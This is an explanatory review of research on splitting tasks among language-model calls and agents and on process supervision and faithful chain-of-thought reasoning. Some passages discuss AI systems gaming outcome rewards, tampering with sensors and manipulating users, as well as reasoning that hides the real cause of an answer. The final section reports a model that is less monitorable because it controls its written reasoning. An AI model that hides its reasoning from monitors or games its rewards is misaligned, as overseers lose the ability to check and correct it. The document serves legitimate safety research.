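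Elicit's method got 38% right. The new way of selecting paragraphs raised this to 55%, and worked examples, now taken from other QASPER questions, raised it to 69%.

The QASPER result is probably the best evidence of the three that the changes were real improvements. In the adherence study, Ought compared seven methods on the same test set and reported the winner, which tends to favour whichever method got lucky. Ought already expected a particular method to win before it turned to QASPER, and the four methods it tried there finished in the same order as before.

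It is less clear that the improvements had much to do with factored cognition. Giving a model worked examples is an ordinary prompting technique that doesn't split up the task. The new selection method does split a paper into paragraphs, but only to find the right ones. Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that their programs mostly helped by making better use of long texts. This helped text-davinci-002 because it couldn't process a whole paper at once, a limit that later models don't have. All these scores are therefore weak evidence of how much a current model would gain from the same programs.

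### Developers who knew the answers

Ought measured its final scores on held-out papers, which were kept separate from those used to develop the programs. Yet the error counts it gave as reasons for changing the programs, 14 out of 48 for placebos and 64 out of 135 for adherence, exactly match the counts on the held-out papers. Ought may have repeated its analysis on those papers for publication. But if the developers studied these errors before making their changes, the final scores are somewhat too high.

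A bigger limitation, as Reppert and colleagues stated, is that the developers always had the correct answers, whereas Ought had set out to find ways of trusting answers that nobody can check. In the vitamin C trial, the developers knew that there was a placebo, so they could go through the trace until they found the step that had missed it. Without that knowledge, they would have had little reason to look, because the model had received a paragraph that didn't describe the placebo, and its failure to conclude that there was one looks reasonable.

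For the case studies, programmers also divided the task in advance and revised the division when it failed. In the creatine recipe, the model did the dividing, though not very well. Having programmers do it is a good way to build a product, but it doesn't test whether narrow workers could have come up with the program themselves.

Reppert and colleagues described nearly all language-model programs so far, including to some extent their own, as fairly simple, even those that made hundreds of model calls. They expected models eventually to take over the whole loop of diagnosing failures and rewriting programs. They also thought complicated programs would need distillation or some other way to cut costs before they could compete with a single model call.

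### ICE after 2022

Ought seems to have mostly stopped developing ICE early in 2023, some months before most of its staff moved to the new company. In March 2026, the newest version in piwheels' release list for the package, *ought-ice*, was still 0.5.0, from February 2023. But the project isn't formally closed. The open-source software index ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the code in April 2025 and didn't list the project as archived.

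Developers already had other tools for writing language-model programs when Ought published its case studies. Reppert and colleagues mentioned LangChain, a Python library for connecting language models to each other and to other software, and Dust, a web service for designing and running language-model applications.

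## Benchmark experiments on splitting work among models

A program that splits a question among many model calls usually uses more compute than a single call. If it also scores higher, the cause may be the splitting or just the extra compute. One model working alone can also use more compute, by reasoning for longer or by trying several times and taking the most common answer. Testing whether splitting helps requires comparing the two approaches with equal compute, which few experiments do strictly.

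### Early experiments with a fixed split

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested amplification and distillation on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model had to work out where a number ends up after a fixed shuffle of the numbers 1 to 64, repeated up to 64 times. This question is easy to split into smaller ones. To find where a number is after eight shuffles, one can ask where it is after four, then ask where a number in that position goes after four more.

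A hand-written algorithm, rather than a person, split the questions, and the model learned from the combined answers without an answer key. It learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions. But Christiano and colleagues had picked tasks with a known split, and said their experiments gave no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

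Novels are a more realistic test. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used versions of GPT-3 that could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time. Their program cut a book into passages, had the model summarise each one, then had it summarise the summaries until one was left. It also gave the model summaries of earlier parts of the book for context. People who had read the books rated the results on a seven-point scale. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people.

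Splitting made human feedback much cheaper because raters could judge a summary of a few pages without reading the whole book, which would have cost over 50 times as much per example. But mistakes in the lower-level summaries accumulated in the higher-level ones, and some arose because the model saw too little of the text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Ought's film-review judges had made the same kind of mistake with quotations.

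A model can also get every part right and still fail to combine them. The compositionality gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it answers correctly. For example, a model might correctly name a novel's author and that person's birthplace, but give the wrong city when asked where the novel's author was born. Splitting the question can help, because a program can put the author's name into the second sub-question. But a single model can do much the same by outputting the name before it continues, so the gap is a reason to use intermediate steps, but not necessarily separate workers.

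### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools such as web search and using the results to decide what to do next. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research and has several subagents look up different things at the same time. Each subagent has its own context and reports to the lead agent, which can then order more searches.

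This system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One question asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The subagents found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent ran slow searches one at a time and failed.

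Anthropic also found that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used alone accounted for 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

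The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how much splitting helps when the amount of compute is equal. Still, a single agent may not be able to make good use of four times as much compute, since its context fills up as it searches. Splitting can be useful just because it lets the system use more compute.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a more careful comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, as single agents and in four kinds of team:

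- In independent teams, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- Centralised teams have a coordinator that hands out tasks and checks the results.
- Decentralised teams discuss the task among themselves over several rounds.
- Hybrid teams have a coordinator and also let agents talk to each other directly.

The table gives the single agents' average success rate, and how much better or worse than that the best and worst kinds of team did.

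| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

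The best-team column makes teams look better than they were overall, because it shows only the best of four teams, chosen after the results were known. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

The financial questions divide naturally into parts that agents can work on independently. One agent can read news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. The coordinator then combines their results.

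The Minecraft tasks don't divide this way. To build a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so assigning separate agents to those jobs wasted time, and the agents also used part of their budget on messages about them.

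Kim and colleagues tried to keep computation equal by giving teams and single agents the same maximum total number of steps. The teams still used more tokens, from 1.6 times as many for independent teams to 6.2 times as many for hybrid ones. On Minecraft planning, the teams did worse despite using more tokens. Their gain on financial analysis is harder to interpret because centralised teams used nearly four times as many tokens on average as single agents.

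### A threshold at 45%

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to their results and derived from it the rule that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible because a good single agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

But the exact number is uncertain because it comes from dividing one estimate by another, and one of these, the general effect of adding agents, is 0.040 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. The table also contains exceptions. Decentralised teams did better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents already did well. Centralised teams did worse than single agents on command-line tasks, even though the single agents were well below the threshold.

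The fitted model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues had held back, compared with 20% for guessing. The result is useful, but it's weaker evidence about new kinds of task because the held-back combinations came from the same six benchmarks. Whether the work divides into parallel parts seems a better guide than the 45% rule.

### How groups of agents fail

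Anthropic's early agents made many of the mistakes people had made in Ought's relay experiment. Some lead agents started 50 subagents for a simple question. In one case, the lead agent instructed its subagents to do little more than research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

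Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent a goal, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits to its task. It also put rules about effort in the prompts, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research. Shah thought such elaborate shared protocols would give copies of a model an advantage over human companies. The instructions helped, but Anthropic still considered agents poor at coordinating in real time, and thought most programming tasks had fewer parts that could be done in parallel than research did.

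Kim and colleagues sorted their agents' errors into bad specifications, agents working at cross purposes, and failures to check results. They followed an earlier study by Cemri and colleagues, which had identified 14 ways that multi-agent systems fail. Kim and colleagues reported that teams whose agents worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, where a coordinator checks the work.

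The 17-fold figure is an estimate, based on token counts, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more wrong answers independent teams gave. Single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time on average and independent teams 37.0%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. That is still a bad result for a method that uses more computation, but it isn't surprising, because independent teams have no step for comparing answers or voting on them.

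Adding agents also increases total token use. In app-development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew.

### A million moves without a mistake

The most extreme example of splitting so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

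Meyerson and colleagues split the task themselves, using one model call for each move. Every prompt included the strategy for solving the puzzle. One simple, well-known strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each call also received the current position and the previous move, and returned its own move and the resulting position for the next call.

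For each move, the program collected at least three answers and accepted one once it was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is correct with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that a lead of *k* votes picks the correct move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong and errors are independent. A program that always accepted the first answer would almost never solve the puzzle. If it waited until one answer led by two votes, it would have about a 35% chance of getting every move right, and with a lead of three the chance would be 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical on such long tasks.

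The program also threw out any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long replies usually meant that the model's reasoning had become confused, and about 10% of them were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. Some steps had unusually high error rates, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long replies mattered mainly for these steps, because voting alone might not have overcome the errors.

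The system made every move correctly, with over three million calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that more advanced reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more, even if they never made a mistake.

This is an impressive demonstration of reliability, but it doesn't show that splitting the work beats using one model at equal cost. As Meyerson and colleagues acknowledged, anyone can write a program to solve the puzzle. A single model that wrote and ran a few lines of code would get the same answer for almost nothing. They didn't allow this because they were testing whether models can carry out a very long procedure, which they distinguished from the insight needed to devise one.

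The puzzle also has features that open questions lack. People already know a strategy that solves it, and the program can tell whether two answers agree by checking whether they're identical. Most importantly, all the next worker needs from the previous half a million moves is the last move and the current position of the disks. If the task were to invest $100,000 to do the most good, nobody could list in advance which facts a later worker would need. Meyerson and colleagues wrote the program for splitting up the work themselves, while Ought had hoped its workers would discover it.

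Still, the result shows that splitting can work on sequential tasks as well as parallel ones, since the Towers of Hanoi is completely sequential. Workers can hand a long chain of steps from one to the next if a short record contains everything that matters. This is much harder with a novel, where a small detail in chapter two may turn out to be important in chapter thirty.

### Keeping a long text out of the prompt

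Ought's workers could pass on a pointer to a book without reading the book. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave language models a similar ability. Their system stores a long text as a variable in a Python session and at first shows the model only basic information, such as the text's length and opening words. The model writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other model calls. The results go into new variables, so they don't fill the main model's context either.

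Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the sub-calls. The table shows scores out of 100 and average costs per question for three of their tests. In the first, the model answers questions using 1,000 documents, which together far exceed GPT-5's limit of 272,000 tokens. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to compare nearly all pairs of entries.

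| Method | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Summarising repeatedly as the context fills | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model without sub-calls | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive model, one layer of sub-calls | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
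| Recursive model, up to three layers | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

This study is unusually informative because it includes results without sub-calls, which separate the effect of splitting the work from the effect of keeping the text out of the prompt. For the 1,000 documents, one layer of sub-calls raised the score by only about three points and more than doubled the cost. The best result came from an ordinary coding agent that could search the text in a file.

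Splitting helped much more on the two tests in which almost every line matters. On OOLONG-Pairs, one layer of sub-calls raised the score from 43.9 to 58.0 and halved the cost. This is the clearest case in these experiments of splitting beating one model without spending more. Classifying thousands of entries is close to ideal for splitting, since each entry can be understood on its own and ordinary code can combine the labels.

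The experiments used only 50 questions from OOLONG and 20 from OOLONG-Pairs. On OOLONG, the recursive model cost about three times as much as GPT-5 alone, which might also have improved with three times the budget. Repeated summarising was probably weaker than it could have been, because Zhang and colleagues used the tiny GPT-5 nano to write the summaries to save money.

More layers can also lower scores. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48 on OOLONG with one layer but 26 with two, and on questions about computer code it did best with no sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to mistakes in the code the model wrote, since each additional layer created another chance for errors.

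Costs also varied widely between runs. The typical recursive run cost less than a typical run of the model alone, but a few runs that did not readily produce an answer cost enough to raise the average above that level. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which tried to reproduce the work with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reported redundant sub-calls, long delays and sudden, very large increases in token use. Ought's budgets were a reasonable precaution against these problems.

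### Who chooses the split

In most of these experiments, people decided how to divide the task, or at least chose a task with an obvious division. Zhang and colleagues later showed how much this matters when they gave GPT-5.2 problems from LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long problems whose parts depend on each other. The model solved 38.7% working alone, 50.6% as a recursive model, and 65.6% as a recursive model with hints about how to split the problems.

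Results differed widely by subject. Without hints, splitting raised the score in chess from 36.6% to 93.0%, but reduced it in mathematics from 26.0% to 5.6% and in computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. With hints, splitting brought the scores in mathematics and computer science to 32.0% and 46.0%, higher than the model had scored alone. So on some problems the model could carry out a good split but didn't find one without hints. The argument that a tree can run any algorithm doesn't settle whether a model will find a good split.

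*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes an agent, DOLORES, that decides how to split each task after receiving it, much as Ought's workers could ask how to approach a question before starting. To count the letter *a* in the name of "the City by the Bay", for example, DOLORES can have a model identify the city as San Francisco and then have ordinary code do the counting. If a part is still too hard, DOLORES splits it again.

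DOLORES scored 24.8% higher on average than the best competing method across four question-answering and research benchmarks. In more than half of the settings, a version built on a model with 8 billion parameters also beat every competing method built on a model four times as large from the same family. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and models with more of them are generally more capable and more expensive to run.

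This is encouraging evidence that a model can choose how to split up work, but the model's prompt included examples to guide it. The researchers made these from people's accounts of how they would approach a task. The 24.8% figure compares DOLORES with other ways of organising model calls, so it doesn't measure the advantage over a single model using the same amount of compute.

Meyerson and colleagues tested a method closer to Ought's full design. Some agents proposed ways to break a task in two, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each half. The method gave promising early results in multiplying large numbers. But multiplication, like the Towers of Hanoi, has a simple, exact procedure.

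### Whether stronger models still need it

In early 2023, a simple practical reason to split a task was that the available models were too weak to do all of it. That reason is much weaker now, because GPT-5 can take in more than 60 times as much text as the model in Ought's case studies, and agents can work alone on much longer tasks. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that teams help less as the underlying models improve, and that the strongest models working alone often outperform teams.

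Anthropic found that performance improved more from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than from doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, teams did slightly worse than single agents at fixing software, one of the most common uses of agents.

Splitting work can still help when the model is stronger. On financial analysis, centralised teams of OpenAI's models, which included GPT-5, succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 46.5% for single agents. Working alone, GPT-5 scored almost zero on OOLONG-Pairs even though the lists fitted in its context, so a model evidently can't always use all of a text at once just because it fits.

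Splitting work can also save time. Anthropic reported that running subagents and searches in parallel made complex research up to 90% faster. That speed may be worth the price of the extra tokens to someone who needs an answer the same day, even if a single agent would eventually find it.

Ought's main reason for splitting questions, though, was that people need to trust answers they can't check, not that models were weak. Meyerson and colleagues make a related argument that a model given only one very small step is easier to monitor and has less opportunity to work with other models toward a harmful result. They didn't test this, and all the benchmarks here use tasks whose answers the researchers could already score.

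## Experiments on checking reasoning step by step

In April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which discusses questions where people can check the reasoning but nobody can score the answers.

### The argument for supervising steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun pointed out that people already trust some conclusions without having seen similar ones confirmed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can reason about the age of the surrounding sediment.

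Long-range forecasts and policy decisions need the same kind of trust. A developer training a model on a vaccine's effects over 30 years would wait 30 years for the first result. Results come much faster when a model is trained to persuade someone in a short conversation or keep people watching videos. If developers only know how to train on results, AI will improve at persuasion sooner than at planning, much as Christiano warned in 2019.

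Their other reason was that a system can game its results. They expected that a capable system would eventually tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that became the easiest way to get a high score.

They gave the example of a system that advises a business on hiring and product launches. Outcome-based training would reward advice that led to higher returns. Process supervision would train the system to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known, and AI tools would help the supervisor examine those decisions. A mixed system would also imitate such decisions, but use predicted returns to choose among options that look about equally good.

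The supervisor in this example still rewards what looks good, which is the problem with human approval that Ought started from. Process supervision is an improvement only if the steps are small enough to judge well and a bad conclusion always requires a step that somebody can recognise as bad. Obfuscated arguments can reach a bad conclusion without such a step.

### Why would anyone keep the steps separate?

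Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that developers can almost always raise any single score by tuning all the parts of a system together, but that the parts then lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had already outperformed more structured ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system could prevent this by having one component review proposed changes and reject any that improved results but made the purpose of each part less clear.

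In the comments, the researcher Ivan Vendrov asked why the maintainers of such a system would include that rule when they would be under strong pressure to optimise for results. Another commenter replied that a system trained only on results may misbehave in unfamiliar situations, which its maintainers would care about even if they ignored larger risks. Vendrov thought process-based systems were more likely to win on cost. For example, a company building a robot arm could combine a general vision network with a general movement network and share the cost of training them with many other users.

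Vendrov also doubted that complex modular systems are easier to make safe. If he knew what developers had optimised a machine-learning system for, he thought he could predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of code. People might therefore supervise better by specifying the result they want. Ought's placebo program gives his view some support, since it surprised its developers. But they could find out why by reading its traces, which a single trained network wouldn't have provided.

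A third commenter worried that nobody knows the right processes to give to models, and that fixed processes might limit the models' creativity. The essay's partial answer is that a system can choose how to split a task, because splitting a task is itself a task.

In July 2023, *Thoughts on process-based supervision* raised a more basic objection. It describes a system that alternates between printing out what it will do next and doing it. The printouts look like a process that people can supervise, but on this view the label "process-based" is "almost a shell game", because a neural network does the work between printouts and nobody can read that part.

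### Readable, causal and correct

The objection distinguishes between properties of a written step that are easy to confuse. Suppose someone asks a model whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, and adds that they think the answer is no. The model writes that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, then answers yes.

These steps are readable, since anyone can follow them. They are correct if the dates are right, and causal if the model answered "yes" because of the dates and would have answered differently with other dates. A model could instead write two wrong dates that favour "no" because the user had suggested that answer. A reader could follow every step and find the mistake by looking up the dates, but the reasoning would leave out the user's suggestion, which led to the answer.

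An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasoning that caused the answer, whether or not that reasoning is correct. A faithful explanation of a bad answer will contain bad reasoning, which is useful to anyone looking for the mistake. Some researchers also require faithful reasoning to be correct, as in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025).

### One context or several

Stuhlmüller had argued that narrow contexts make visible reasoning more likely to be the real cause of a conclusion. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this directly. They compared three methods:

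- With chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one continuous context and then answers.
- With chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes sub-questions and answers to them, but still in one context.
- With factored decomposition, it answers each sub-question in a separate context and then combines the answers, as in Ought's creatine recipe.

In factored decomposition, a later sub-question can include an earlier answer. The model keeps revising its list of sub-questions until it has enough information to answer the original question.

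The questions were multiple-choice, with 300 from each of four benchmarks. Topics included elementary science and common misconceptions, and some questions required several facts to answer. The model tested was built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, so the figures are now out of date.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues first looked for ignored reasoning, where the model's answer doesn't depend on what it has written. They cut the reasoning off after each step and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. They also had the model insert a mistake into a step, write the rest of the reasoning from there, and answer again. If the answer changes, the reasoning probably influenced it.

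The other two tests looked for biased reasoning, where something absent from the model's written reasoning affects its answer. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer. In the other, the correct choice was "A" in every worked example in the prompt. The researchers confirmed that the suggestion and the pattern almost never appeared in the written reasoning.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
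|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Effect of a wrong suggestion on accuracy | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Effect of "A" in every example | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

The results with the wrong suggestion are the best evidence for separate contexts. The model was more susceptible to the suggestion when it wrote and answered sub-questions in one context than when it used ordinary chain of thought. Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts reduced the damage by about two-thirds, presumably because most of the prompts no longer included the suggestion. Some damage remained because the prompts for writing the sub-questions and combining the answers still included it.

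On ordinary questions, using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points compared with chain of thought. When the user suggested a wrong answer, separate contexts were more accurate. Subtracting each method's loss from its normal score gives about 73% for separate contexts and 65% for chain of thought. The method's value therefore depends partly on how often the input is misleading.

The tests for ignored reasoning are harder to interpret. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model already answered 79.7% of the questions correctly, so it often may not have needed the reasoning. It could also correct an inserted mistake in later steps. Its unchanged answer would then count against chain of thought, even though the model had made good use of the text. An answer that depends heavily on every step is easier to check, but a single bad step is also more likely to make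 it wrong.

Like Ought's participants, the model had trouble writing sub-questions that made sense on their own. When a sub-question went unanswered, the model sometimes repeated it without fixing it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't train the model to split questions, and they thought such training might reduce the loss of accuracy.

Nobody seems to have repeated the three-way comparison on a recent reasoning model. Related tests of newer models give mixed results. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) measures how closely small open models' answers follow the intermediate structures the models produce. On one dataset, Qwen-3 4B scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on one measure of faithfulness, and Llama-3.2 3B between 0.16 and 0.28. The larger Qwen-3 8B scored lower than the 4B model, between 0.63 and 0.74. These results don't show what separate contexts would add, but they suggest that the 2023 figures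 may not hold for other models.

Researchers have also developed a test in which they change a fact that a model's reasoning presents as decisive and see whether the answer changes accordingly. *Position* (2026) proposes using such tests to train models as well as to evaluate them.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

Developers can also train models on the steps, as Ought wanted. Stuhlmüller and Byun had credited Jonathan Uesato with some of the ideas in their essay, and later that year his team at DeepMind compared training on steps with training on final answers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school maths problems. One version learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer, regardless of the steps. Another learned to imitate step-by-step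 solutions written by people.

At test time the model produced 96 solutions to each problem. It then either took the most common answer or used a reward model, a separate model trained to score solutions. A reward model can learn from final answers or from people's judgements of each step. The last column below gives the share of correct final answers whose reasoning contained at least one mistake.

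| Model trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong answer | Right answer, faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Results | Reward model trained on results | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on results | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

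Training on results gave nearly as many right answers as training on reasoning steps, and needed only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But far more of its right answers came from faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man called Tyrion uses six face masks a day. The model reached the correct total of 12 for two days after falsely writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

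The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 12.4% in the table would be 2.1% if both raters had to object and 22.8% if one was enough. The corresponding figures for the last row are 0.5% and 6.5%. Steps do better under either rule, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the reward model trained on results had largely learned to judge steps. Its scores agreed more often with people's judgements of the steps (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). When they trained the results-based model to score well with this reward model, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They suspected that checking steps was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They also warned that maths may be unusual, because a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer, whereas manipulating users could well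 raise their satisfaction ratings.

### More labels and harder problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The researchers trained a reward model based on GPT-4 on these labels, and scored each solution by multiplying the model's probabilities that each step was correct. Multiplying had made a correct argument look doubtful in Ought's tutorial, but it does less harm when the scores are only used to rank solutions to the same problem.

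Using this reward model to choose among many solutions solved 78.2% of a sample of difficult competition problems. On recent exams that couldn't have been in the model's training data, the same method solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used the large reward model trained on steps in place of human labellers and changed only the kind of feedback. Feedback on steps gave better results at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues thought this also explained why Uesato and colleagues had found similar numbers of right answers with both kinds of feedback. A small amount of feedback on steps performs about as well as a large amount of feedback on results, and feedback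 on steps does better when there is plenty of both.

They called the gain a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. This claim goes somewhat beyond the experiment, because they trained a reward model to judge steps but never used it to train the model that wrote the solutions. The study shows that step labels produce a better judge, but it did not test whether they produce a model that reasons well or safely.

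The labelling also relied on knowing the answers, as Ought's case studies had. Labellers could see the correct final answer, and the researchers mostly gave them solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. The researchers estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful, but the method can't be used for a 30-year forecast, because nobody knows the answer yet.

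### How Ought's prediction turned out

In January 2023, Reppert and colleagues predicted that without scalable infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

This has held up well on performance. Developers have since trained reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, mainly by rewarding final results that a program can check, like the answer to a maths problem or whether code passes its tests. These models write long chains of thought, but the reward usually doesn't depend on the individual steps.

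Developers have since built some of the missing infrastructure. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several ways to label steps without human annotators. In one of them, Math-Shepherd, a model continues from a given step many times, and the step is scored by how often the model reaches the right answer. If eight out of ten attempts succeed, the step gets a high score. This saves the cost of human labeling, but it scores steps by their results, so it needs a known answer and can reward a wrong step that happens to lead to it. Much of what developers now call process supervision therefore lacks the independence from results that Ought wanted.

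LeanPRM trains a judge that reads ordinary language, using labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. These labels don't depend on whether a solution ends in the right answer. The method suits mathematics, but Lean can't check whether a historical comparison supports a forecast.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that reward models trained on steps typically fail on maths harder than the two standard benchmarks used in the experiments above, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that a learned judge of steps can be gamed, and that an exact check of the final answer removes much of that risk. In maths, therefore, the danger that Ought had associated with results now applies more to the steps.

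The prediction was right about the direction, but it's unclear whether better infrastructure would have changed the outcome, since nobody has published a comparison that put equal effort into both approaches on a leading model. The prediction also concerned only performance. Exact checks don't exist for most policy questions, and even for agents that use tools, developers often have to estimate the value of a single action from the final result. Ought's case for judging steps on such questions is about as strong as it was in 2022, but it has hardly been tested since then.

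### Readable reasoning in 2026

Developers could read a model's chain of thought even when they had trained the model on results. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called reading these chains a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In April 2026, OpenAI still listed among its research the reassuring finding that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought.

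GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scored 60.9% for controlling its own written reasoning, up from 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The decrease appeared at most lengths of output, and the model card called it "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

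OpenAI added that its concerns about evasion came largely from tests where it had told the model to avoid detection. It had found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. These points make the result less alarming for Astra, but better behavior doesn't make a model easier to check.

Monitorability is also narrower than faithfulness. A chain of thought might reveal less about misbehaviour and still accurately describe how the model solved a maths problem. OpenAI's results therefore don't measure how far an ordinary user can rely on Astra's explanations, but they do show that written reasoning doesn't necessarily become more revealing as models improve.

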